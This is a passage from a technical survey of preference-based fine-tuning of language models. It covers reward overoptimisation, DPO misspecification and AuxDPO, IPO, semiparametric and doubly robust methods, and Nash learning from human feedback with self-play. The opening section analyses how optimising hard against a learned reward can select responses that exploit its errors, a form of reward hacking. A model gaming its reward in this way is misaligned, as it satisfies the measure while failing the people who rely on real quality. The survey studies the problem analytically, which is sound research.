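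The problem remains even when a system uses only the order of the rewards. Kwa and colleagues also consider a system that accepts any response whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects responses that are no better on average than the reference policy's.

The penalty does work under more favourable conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β makes the true reward grow without limit. Independence is essential here. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1, and the learned reward is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has normally distributed errors with variance 4. The errors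 average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre responses with lucky errors. The true reward of the selected responses then approaches 1, however hard one optimises. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, those with a true reward near 1 need the least luck.)

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, they found that a policy that wrote the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.03. This suggests that heavy tails weren't a problem for these reward models, although a stronger search might find sequences with higher scores.

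If errors usually have light tails, some other mechanism must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between the error and the true reward, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the learned reward. But a cap does not remove the dependence, and it distorts the objective where extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an agent that trades stocks.

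## Training the policy directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model for the policy to exploit. This is possible because the reward for which a policy would be optimal can be computed from the policy itself. Besides the Bradley-Terry model, DPO assumes that the language model can express the best penalised policy for the latent reward r*. If it can't, DPO can make the language model worse, even when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited.

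### What DPO asks of the policy class

For two responses to the same prompt, define the margin

m(y, y') = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − log( π(y' | x) / π_ref(y' | x) ).

The margin m is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of y over y'. DPO models the probability that raters prefer y as σ(β m), so β m serves as the reward difference.

If a policy could set the probability of every response separately, its margins could reproduce any reward. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so its policies correspond to only a small subset of rewards. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the reward in this subset that is closest to r*, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. An ordinary reward model performs the same KL projection, but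 in DPO the language model's limits determine which rewards are available.

In their example, three responses have latent rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each leaves the preferences unchanged and gives 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and writes the responses with probabilities proportional to

e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each of the three responses probability 1/3. A policy with parameter θ can represent only the rewards βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shared constant. The third response's reward must therefore be exactly halfway between the other two, but its true reward is the lowest.

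Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Raters prefer the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, so DPO sets βθ to about 1. With β = 5, θ is about 0.2. But the policy can only raise the first response's probability by lowering that of the second, which is the best response. The first response's probability rises from 33% to 40%, the second's falls from 33% to 27%, and the mean reward falls from 1 to 0.94.

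Two-stage RLHF avoids this mistake. A reward model with a free score for each response recovers the rewards 1, 2 and 0 from the same data, as long as raters at least occasionally compare the second response with another. Maximising the penalised objective then gives θ ≈ −0.11 and a mean reward of 1.04. The policy class is equally limited, but two-stage RLHF selects the best policy within it instead of the policy whose margins best predict the labels.

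The error comes from the imbalance in the comparisons. Coverage is adequate, because the reference policy produces all three responses equally often. If raters compare the first and third responses c times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once c exceeds about 3.6. If both responses in each pair came from the reference policy, the three pairs would be equally common and DPO would choose θ ≈ −0.09, close to the RLHF solution. The reversal therefore requires an unbalanced dataset, which can arise when someone filters the data or assembles it from other models' outputs.

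### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy starts from the question of which features of a reward matter to RLHF when the policy class is limited. They answer it for large β, where the trained policy stays near the reference policy. The best parameters are then approximately

θ_ref + (1/β) F⁻¹ E[ r*(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y | x) ],

where the average is over the reference policy's responses, ∇ log π_ref is the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely, and the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. The reward enters only through this average. Two rewards with the same average lead to the same policy, however different they are otherwise.

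In the example, the average depends only on the difference between the first two rewards. Adding the same amount to both does not change the policy that RLHF produces.

AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset, δ, and replaces DPO's βm with βm + δ(y) − δ(y'). It allows only offsets for which the average of δ ∇ log π_ref is zero, so they do not change the RLHF solution. In the example, the first two responses must share an offset. With βθ = −0.5, the policy's own rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 bring the totals to exactly 1, 2 and 0. Every pair is now fit perfectly, so the result no longer depends on how often raters compared each one. With β = 5, the result is θ = −0.1, close to the exact optimum of −0.11.

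Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained the largest on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro's own questions gave 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. In a second test, which checked whether the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and training data.

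The theory may not explain these gains. In full fine-tuning, a model's parameters far outnumber the responses in the dataset. If the directions ∇ log π_ref for those responses are linearly independent, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO is the same as DPO. In practice, AuxDPO imposes the condition as a penalty on each batch, so the offsets can be nonzero. They might then help in some other way, for instance by compensating for noisy labels. The experiments also don't compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF, whose solution it is meant to approximate.

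### When DPO and two-stage RLHF differ

Gopalan's example pairs a perfect reward model with a limited policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse the other combinations. They assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, data are unlimited and every optimisation succeeds. They judge each policy by the penalised objective under r*.

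| Reward model can express r* | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can be better |

Nika and colleagues' upper bounds had already suggested the results in the middle two rows, but these results compare the policies directly. In the last row, the methods tie if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy class. In that case, online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, can beat both. It doesn't always close the gap in the second row, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective.

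It is tempting to think that the second and third rows are equally likely, since developers often build both models from the same language model. Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect the policy to fall short first. A reward model only has to judge a finished response. The best policy has to choose each token according to

q(token) = β log E[ exp( q(next token) / β ) ],

where the average is over what the reference policy would write next, and q equals r* at the final token. At every step, the policy must in effect foresee how well the reference policy would finish the answer from there. That is a harder function to learn than the reward itself, much as it is easier to spot an error in a finished proof than to know after two lines whether the proof will work.

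Limited data can also make DPO less accurate than RLHF, even when both model classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of roughly √(k log d / n). For 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.03, ignoring constants. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows, and beyond about a million comparisons in this example, the bounds no longer imply an advantage for RLHF.

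Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the best RLHF policy favours the response that people prefer, which it won't do if the reference policy is too strongly biased towards the worse one.

Their own equations don't support the "only if". Suppose that the reference policy produces the worse of two responses 100 times as often as the better one, that the rewards differ by 1, and that β = 1. The best RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e, so it still produces the worse one about 37 times as often, which violates the condition. DPO gives the same policy, because raters prefer the better response 73% of the time and DPO's loss is lowest when σ(m) is 0.73, or m = 1. The example does show that neither method guarantees a model that favours the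 better response, because both weigh the raters' preference against the reference policy's probabilities. Yang and colleagues propose a constraint that forces the policy to favour the better response. A developer may well want that, but it replaces the goal that DPO and RLHF share.

### Replacing the log-odds with the probability

DPO also has trouble with nearly unanimous preferences. If raters prefer y to y' with probability p, DPO's ideal margin is log(p / (1 − p)) / β. This margin grows without limit as p approaches 1. At p = 1 it is infinite for every finite β, so the KL penalty cannot stop the policy from reducing the probability of y' to zero, however large β is.

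This happens easily in practice, since one label per pair always gives an observed share of 0 or 1. Even with three raters per pair, if the true probability of choosing y is 80%, all three will agree on y for about half of such pairs. A separate reward model has the same problem, but a developer can stop its training early or penalise large rewards, which keeps the scores finite when the KL penalty is applied. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that leaving out the reward model removes this restraint.

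Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place RLHF and DPO in a larger family of objectives:

maximise over π: E[ Ψ( P(y ≻ y' | x) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y' comes from a fixed distribution D, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average is the reward of y minus a constant, and the objective is the usual one. The log-odds stretch the difference between 99% and 99.99% as much as the difference between 50% and 99%. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces them with the probability itself, Ψ(p) = p, which can't exceed 1.

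As with DPO, one can turn the objective into a loss on recorded comparisons:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( m(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ].

The DPO loss always falls as the margin between a winner and a loser grows, whereas the IPO loss has a target margin and penalises overshooting it. If y wins with probability p, the target is 1/(2β) a fraction p of the time and −1/(2β) otherwise, and the average of these targets, (p − ½)/β, minimises the expected loss.

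The table compares how much DPO and IPO multiply the odds of y over y'. When preferences are near 50%, log-odds change four times as fast as probabilities, so a β of 1 for DPO corresponds to 0.25 for IPO.

| Raters who prefer y | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 99 | 7.1 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 7.4 |
| 100% | no limit | 7.4 |

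With more than two responses, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp(s(y)/β), where s(y) is the probability that y beats a draw from D. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with this average win probability, the Borda score, as the reward. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from D, IPO therefore ranks responses in the same order as a Bradley-Terry reward with a free score for each response, and only the sizes of the gaps differ. In the earlier example, IPO would also favour the solid response B over the divisive response A under equal sampling.

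IPO needs no latent reward and remains valid when majority preferences form a cycle. But a response's Borda score still depends on which responses it is compared with, and IPO still determines the policy from the margins between responses. It would fail in Gopalan's example in the same way as DPO. The margin between the first and third responses is θ, and the first wins 73% of the time, so IPO sets θ to about 0.23/β, which is again positive.

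The cap on the margin is a drawback when raters unanimously prefer an answer because it is right. If the reference policy rarely gives that answer, IPO can't raise its odds over a wrong answer by more than a factor of e^(1/(2β)), even if the right answer wins every comparison in the data. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach a loss of zero while the policy still favours the wrong answer. With β = 0.25 and a reference policy that favours the wrong answer 20 to 1, the trained policy favours it 2.7 to 1.

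The loss also constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out for both IPO and DPO. If training makes both responses ten times less likely, the ratio stays the same, but the lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data.

The original evidence for IPO came from small illustrative problems, where DPO overfitted and IPO did not. Results with language models are mixed. In Gopalan and colleagues' tests with the 8-billion-parameter model, IPO scored 31.7% on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 27.1% for DPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, the two methods scored almost the same. With a 1-billion-parameter model, DPO did better than IPO on one of the other tests.

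### Leaving the link unknown

IPO gives up the latent reward along with the logistic link. One can also keep the reward and give up only the link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that

P(y ≻ y' | x) = F( r*(x, y) − r*(x, y') )

for some increasing function F that nobody has to know. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays within a fixed budget. For this policy, as for the usual RLHF solution, reward differences equal a constant times the margins. The constant is unknown, but so is F, which can absorb it. If the policy class contains the best policy, then for that policy the chance that y wins depends on nothing but m(y, y'). Economists call this a single-index model, since one number carries all the relevant information about a pair.

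Even with F free, the labels can determine the policy's margins up to scale. Suppose we distort the margins with some curve and adjust F to compensate. The distorted numbers must still be margins of a policy, so the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Only rescaling by a constant preserves these sums, and the scale doesn't matter because the KL budget fixes how far the policy finally moves. The argument requires at least three possible responses to a prompt and enough variety in the margins, but the dataset need not contain three responses to any single prompt.

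Kallus develops three ways to fit the policy:

- PSPO finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve from margins to win rates that fits the labels best, and picks the policy whose curve fits best overall. It converges to the right policy, but the theory doesn't say how fast.
- OSPO estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar margins. An error in the curve affects the policy only through its square and related small terms. For simple policy classes the error shrinks like √(log n / n), almost as fast as one could hope for with a known link. The curve need not be increasing, so OSPO can return the policy upside down, and a final check on the labels corrects the sign.
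- RSPO needs no curve. It looks for a policy under which the comparisons that y won have larger margins than the comparisons that y lost.

The practical version of RSPO is close to DPO. Let m_i be the margin of the winner over the loser in comparison i. With β absorbed into the margins, DPO minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−m_i)), which pushes each winner ahead of its own loser. The practical version of RSPO instead sums log(1 + e^(−(m_i + m_j))) over pairs of comparisons. If one margin in a pair is negative, the pair's loss is small when the other margin is large and positive, but large when the other margin is near zero. This uses information about how decisive the comparisons were relative to each other. It also reintroduces a logistic curve, and the theorem for RSPO doesn't directly cover this version.

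Kallus tested the methods with simulated raters whose link function was the average of σ(4(u − s)) and σ(4(u + s)), where u is the reward difference. When s = 0 the link is logistic. When s = 1.5 it has a flat stretch in the middle, so a response with a reward lead of 1 wins only 56% of comparisons, but one with a lead of 2 wins 94%. In a small problem with ten responses and 1,000 comparisons, every method did well with the logistic link. DPO got steadily worse as s grew, and so did the practical version of RSPO, though it was more robust when s was small. PSPO's results barely changed but were not as good as OSPO's, which were the best throughout.

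The second experiment used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, 5,000 prompts and an existing reward model as the true reward. DPO again did worse as the link moved away from logistic. This time the practical version of RSPO was the steadiest of the new methods, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisy results. Kallus advises reading the results only qualitatively because the experiment had four repetitions. The experiment also can't measure how far real raters' links are from logistic.

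A model with an unknown link function F can describe a population in which half the raters choose at random, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot. It still cannot describe cyclic majorities or the car buyers in Shah and colleagues' example. F must also be the same for every prompt, so the model excludes raters whose choices are less noisy on cooking questions than on legal ones.

The method also keeps DPO's assumption about the policy class. Kallus notes that without this assumption the three learners may have different target policies, none of which need be close to the best. In Gopalan's example, PSPO would again choose a positive θ, because a negative θ would give a negative margin to the response that usually wins.

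*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids both assumptions by comparing policies instead of fitting margins to old labels. Its algorithm nudges all the parameters in a random direction, then generates one batch of outputs from the old policy and another from the nudged one. Raters say which batch is better. After many such votes, the algorithm moves in the random direction if the majority favoured the nudged policy, and in the opposite direction if not. It uses only the sign of the difference in average reward, so it works with any increasing link. In Gopalan's example, lowering θ slightly raises the mean reward, and raters would notice the improvement if the batches were large enough.

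Every training step needs fresh comparisons, and raters must judge whole batches by their average quality. The bound on the error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and halving the part that depends on the number of votes takes 16 times as many votes. Training is also guaranteed only to bring the policy near a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy.

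### Doubly robust alignment

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, return to IPO's goal of a high win rate against the reference policy, but estimate that win rate differently. Their data consist of two responses y₁ and y₂ from the reference policy and a label z, which is 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost. There are two obvious ways to use such data to predict how a new policy π would fare:

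- Fit a preference model ĝ, generate responses from π, and let ĝ compare them with the recorded ones. The answer is wrong if ĝ is.
- Reweight the recorded labels by w(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), so that responses typical of π count for more. The answer is wrong if one has the wrong π_ref, as can happen when the responses came from someone else's model or a mixture of models.

Doubly robust estimation, a technique from medical statistics and economics, combines the two. For each record it computes

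½ [ ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂) ] + ½ [ w(y₁) − w(y₂) ] [ z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) ],

with y drawn from π, and averages over the data. The first term is the preference model's prediction. The second uses the model's mistakes on recorded pairs to correct it.

Suppose that the reference policy writes A and B equally often, that π always writes A, and that raters prefer A to B 80% of the time. Counting A against A as a tie, the true win rate of π over the reference policy is 65%. If the preference model predicts 50% for every pair, its own estimate of the win rate is 50%. The correct weights are 2 for A and 0 for B. Half of the records compare A with B, and the correction averages 30 points on those, so it adds 15 points overall and gives exactly 65%.

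Suppose instead that the preference model is right, but the developer wrongly believes the reference policy writes A 80% of the time. The weight for A is then 1.25 instead of 2. The estimate remains unbiased, because the preference model's errors average zero and so the correction does too, whatever the weights are. If both the preference model and the assumed reference policy are wrong, the correction recovers only part of the missing 15 points and the estimate is 59%. In general, the bias is proportional to the product of the two errors, so it is small if either error is small.

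Xu and colleagues train the policy to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty, and call the method DRPO. They prove that its win rate against the reference policy falls short of the best available by at most a multiple of

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in π_ref) × (error in ĝ),

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. The result needs neither a latent reward nor a policy class that contains the overall best policy, because it compares the trained policy only with others in the class. If the Bradley-Terry model does hold, a similar bound applies to the latent reward. The corresponding bound for PPO contains the full error in the reward, and the one for DPO contains the full error in π_ref.

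The guarantee requires every policy in the class to keep its weights w below a fixed bound. This is hard to satisfy for whole responses because small differences at each token multiply over a long text. The team therefore clips large weights during training, but this makes those weights wrong and leaves only partial protection against a bad preference model. Even a developer who knows π_ref exactly, having generated both responses and stored their probabilities, has this problem.

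A test on film reviews supported the theory. The task was to estimate a win rate whose true value was 68.1%. The wrong preference model gave random numbers as outputs, and the wrong reference policy was the model from before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error was large and hardly shrank after 800 comparisons. The error was much smaller when either was right, and it was close to zero with both right and 1,500 comparisons.

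The training results are more uneven. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the available reference policy was known to be faulty, GPT-4o as judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time, with the highest rate against IPO. DRPO and IPO pursue the same objective, so such a gap must come from estimation, tuning or the faulty reference policy. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time but only matched DPO. DRPO did better with a preference model that doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, so the choice of ĝ still matters in practice.

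Earlier work by some of the same researchers corrects only the noise. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the ordinary reward model and add a second, more flexible preference model. They subtract the loss that the second model predicts on the recorded pairs and add the loss that the second model predicts on new pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy is right, the two terms cancel on average, so the fit has the same target as before but varies less from one dataset to another.

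On HH-RLHF, judges favoured 77% to 81% of the resulting responses over those of the baselines. The theory attributes the policy's shortfall partly to chance and partly to the reward model's misfit. The method reduces the first part but does not change the second.

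## Optimising against the oracle without a reward

IPO and DRPO train a policy to beat one fixed opponent, usually the reference policy. This goal makes sense for any oracle, but a policy that beats the reference policy can still lose to another one. A more demanding goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Theorists call this a Nash policy because it is a Nash equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy, both policies respond to the same prompt, and the oracle decides which response wins.

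### Why a Nash policy always exists

Take one prompt with a finite list of possible responses, and write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a response from π beats a response from π'. A policy's guaranteed win rate is its win rate against the opponent that does best against it. Let v be the highest guaranteed win rate that any policy can achieve,

v = max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, swapping the maximum and the minimum doesn't change v, because policies can randomise. Since P(π ≻ π') = 1 − P(π' ≻ π), we get

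v = min_π' max_π [ 1 − P(π' ≻ π) ] = 1 − max_π' min_π P(π' ≻ π) = 1 − v.

The last step holds because both players choose from the same policies, so the second maximum is v again with the players swapped. Therefore v = ½, and a policy that achieves it is a Nash policy. The proof needs only the rule that the two probabilities for a pair add up to 1, so it holds without a reward or transitivity.

Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. We look for probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C that make the policy tie with each of the three responses, since it then ties with every mixture of them too. Against an opponent that always writes A, the policy's chance of winning is 0.3 above one half when it writes C and 0.1 below one half when it writes B, so a tie requires 0.3 p_C = 0.1 p_B. Similarly, a tie with B requires 0.1 p_A = 0.2 p_C. Since the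 probabilities sum to 1, p_A = 1/3, p_B = 1/2 and p_C = 1/6, and this policy also ties with C.

Each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C's easy win over A therefore makes the policy write B more often, since an opponent would tend to write C and B beats C.

Unlike a fitted reward, the Nash policy doesn't depend on which pairs raters saw. In the earlier example with a divisive response A, a solid response B and a weak response C, A beats each of the others 55% of the time, so the Nash policy always outputs A. Adding eight paraphrases of B doesn't change this, because A beats those too.

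The Nash policy comes from voting theory, where it is a lottery over candidates. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984, among others. In 2015, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues called it the "von Neumann winner" and made it the goal for a learner that only sees which of two actions won. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied it to language models and called the approach Nash learning from human feedback. They train a network to predict which of two responses will win, then look for the Nash policy under its predictions.

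### The game with a KL penalty

Munos and colleagues treat the preference probabilities as known and study how to compute the policy. Ye and colleagues ask how well one can learn it from labels. Their game includes the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy:

J(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

(They write η for 1/β.) The first player tries to raise J and the second tries to lower it, so each is penalised for moving away from π_ref. This game has exactly one Nash policy.

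If the opponent's policy is fixed, the first player faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward of a response is its probability of beating that opponent. The closed-form solution from RLHF therefore applies. A Nash policy is its own best opponent, so it must satisfy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( P(y ≻ π* | x) / β ) / Z(x).

IPO has the same formula, but with a fixed distribution in place of π* on the right-hand side. When β is large, π* stays close to π_ref, so if IPO's fixed distribution is π_ref, the two methods give nearly the same policy.

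A strong penalty can therefore undo the main advantage of the Nash policy. In the example with the divisive and the solid response, suppose the reference policy writes all three responses equally often. Solving the equation shows that the penalised Nash policy favours B, the Borda winner, whenever β is above about 0.18. At β = 0.1 it favours A, but still writes B about 41% of the time.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

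Ye and colleagues' offline algorithm applies pessimism to preference models instead of rewards. It starts with a class of N models, each of which predicts the probability that one response is preferred to another.

1. Find the model P̂ that makes the recorded labels most probable.
2. Keep every model P in the class whose predictions on the recorded pairs are close to those of P̂, so that the squared differences add up to at most log(N/δ).
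3. Score each policy by the lowest value of J that any opponent can force under any of the remaining models.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Their theorem assumes that the class contains the true oracle and that the comparisons are independent. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case value of J for the chosen policy then falls short of ½ by at most

4 √( 2 C log(N/δ) / n ),

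where n is the number of comparisons and C measures coverage. The bound has no counterpart to κ, the factor for converting probabilities into reward differences, because here the goal is itself a probability.

This guarantee has a more demanding coverage term, C, than the guarantee for a latent reward, which needed only good coverage of the target policy. C is the largest value, over all models in the class and *all opponents*, of the model's squared error on the Nash policy's win rate against the opponent, divided by the model's mean squared error on the recorded pairs. Both errors are differences from P̂.

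A small example shows why opponents matter. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and never writes C, and the labels show that A and B tie. In one possible case, A beats C 70% of the time and C always beats B, so always writing A is a Nash policy. In another, A and B swap roles, so always writing B is a Nash policy. The data cover both policies well but don't show which case is true. Whatever policy the developer chooses, even one that hedges by sometimes writing C, some response beats it at least 58% of the time in one of the two cases. This couldn't happen with a latent reward, because A and B tie and so would have equal rewards and do equally well against C.

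*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* constructs two oracles for which the data cover a Nash policy well, and proves that every learning method still fails on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has. On that oracle, the gap is at least 1/8 in the paper's units, which means the strongest opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

That result applies to the game without a penalty. Wu and colleagues, whose work on greedy sampling also deals with general oracles, show that covering a single policy is enough once both players incur a KL penalty, because the penalty keeps every plausible opponent close to the reference policy. In the example, an opponent that wrote C would incur an infinite penalty. The guarantee is also weaker, because it gives little assurance against rivals that write responses the reference policy would almost never produce.

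*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* offers a compromise by adding a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes a rare response common. The resulting policy is hard to beat if, for every policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as its strongest opponent does. The algorithm needs only standard supervised learning, whereas nobody can carry out steps 3 and 4 of Ye and colleagues' method for a real language model.

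Ye and colleagues themselves doubt that fixed datasets provide enough coverage. They cite measurements by Anthropic in which RLHF made responses, on average, more than e^25 (about 70 billion) times as likely as under the initial model. They also considered training a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on responses written by a 7-billion-parameter version. The average KL divergence between the two was 456 on 15,000 prompts. These figures don't measure C directly, since a well-chosen class of models might generalise from one kind of response to another. But such large differences make it hard to rely on the theorem, and Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should collect new comparisons during training.

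### Do pairwise models predict preferences better?

Every method for finding a Nash policy needs a source of pairwise preferences, which in practice is usually a trained model. Ye and colleagues' larger pairwise model beat its Bradley-Terry counterpart by 7 points on the reasoning part of RewardBench. They tuned the training settings mainly for the Bradley-Terry model, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate the pairwise model's advantage.

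A pairwise model has to read every pair of responses, which means 4,950 evaluations to compare a hundred responses. Zhang and colleagues propose a general preference model that reads each response only once. Instead of one score, it gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two, and the log-odds that (a, b) beats (a', b') are

a b' − b a'.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so display order can't affect the prediction. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a − a', which is the Bradley-Terry model. If three responses are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, they form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. With enough numbers per response, the model can represent any table of log-odds.

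Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four sets of cyclic preferences they had built from UltraFeedback, for instance by preferring honest answers to truthful ones, truthful to helpful, and helpful to honest. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. On RewardBench, the average rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter starting model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The new model's averages are the best from four list sizes, so the comparison slightly favours it.

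As with Ye and colleagues' results, the RewardBench gains need not come from cycles, since the test has only two responses per prompt. The reasoning scores give some support to the idea that Ye and colleagues' model did well because it could read two solutions side by side. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which can represent cycles but reads each response separately, scored about a point lower than Bradley-Terry on reasoning. But their smaller model improved on reasoning by up to 5.6 points, so the evidence is mixed.

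### Self-play

A developer can't solve the game by listing every response, so practical algorithms let the policy play against itself. Let π_t be the policy after t rounds. The basic update makes a response more likely if it often beats the current policy:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) exp( γ P(y ≻ π_t | x) ),

where γ is the step size. In the example with win rates of 60%, 70% and 80%, suppose that the policy starts with equal probabilities. B and C then each beat it 53% of the time and A beats it 43% of the time. One round with γ = 1 lowers A's probability from 33% to 31% and raises the others to 34%. In the next round B gains on C, because the policy now writes A, the response that C beats most easily, less often.

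As with DPO, the normalising sum cancels when one compares two responses. Write m_t(y, y') for the margin between y and y', measured against π_t instead of π_ref. The update then requires

m_t(y, y') = γ [ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t) ].

The right side contains win rates that nobody has measured, but the algorithm doesn't need to estimate them. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, show that single labels are enough. Each round has three steps:

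1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt.
2. A rater or a preference model picks the winner.
3. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of ( m_t(y_w, y_l) − γ/2 )².

This is the IPO loss, with π_t as both the reference policy and the source of the pairs. A single label per pair is enough because each response's opponent is a random draw from π_t, so the response's wins and losses average to its win rate against π_t.

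The theory guarantees only that the *average* of the policies from all rounds approaches a Nash policy, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. The latest policy may never settle. If the current policy produces A too often, the next update increases whatever beats A, later updates increase whatever beats that, and the policy circles the solution. Using the average would mean storing every version of the language model and picking one at random for each response.

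Penalising the policy for moving away from a fixed policy stops the circling. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call this fixed policy a magnet. With a small enough step size, the distance between the latest policy and the solution of the penalised game shrinks by a constant factor each round. But this solution is not the Nash policy of the original game, as the example with β above 0.18 showed. Wang and colleagues therefore move the magnet to this solution, solve the penalised game again, and repeat. They prove that the successive solutions approach a Nash policy of the original game.

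Moving the magnet also removes the limit on how far the policy can drift from π_ref. If a fixed preference model supplies the labels, the policy can eventually produce responses unlike any the model was trained on. The penalty toward π_ref distorts the solution, but it also keeps the policy where the preference model is reliable.

### What the experiments show

Ye and colleagues' online method trains two policies. The first approximates the Nash policy under the current preference model. The second is meant to produce responses the model is most uncertain about, so that comparing the two policies' responses is informative. In practice, they ran self-play for the first and took the best of four of its responses for the second. After three rounds, a simulated oracle preferred the online model's answers to those of an offline IPO model 78% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4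 compares answers with its own, the online model won 17.7% of comparisons, against 9.4% for offline IPO and 9.3% for offline DPO. The experiment doesn't include online DPO, so the improvement could come from the new comparisons instead of the game.

Zhang and colleagues' results better isolate the effect of the preference model. They used self-play to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, taking preferences from either their general preference model or a Bradley-Terry model. The general model led to higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but also to longer answers. After the third round, the length-adjusted win rate was lower with the general model in all four comparisons. In one of them, switching from the Bradley-Terry model to the general model raised the raw win rate from 44% to 48% but lowered the adjusted rate from 42% to 38%.

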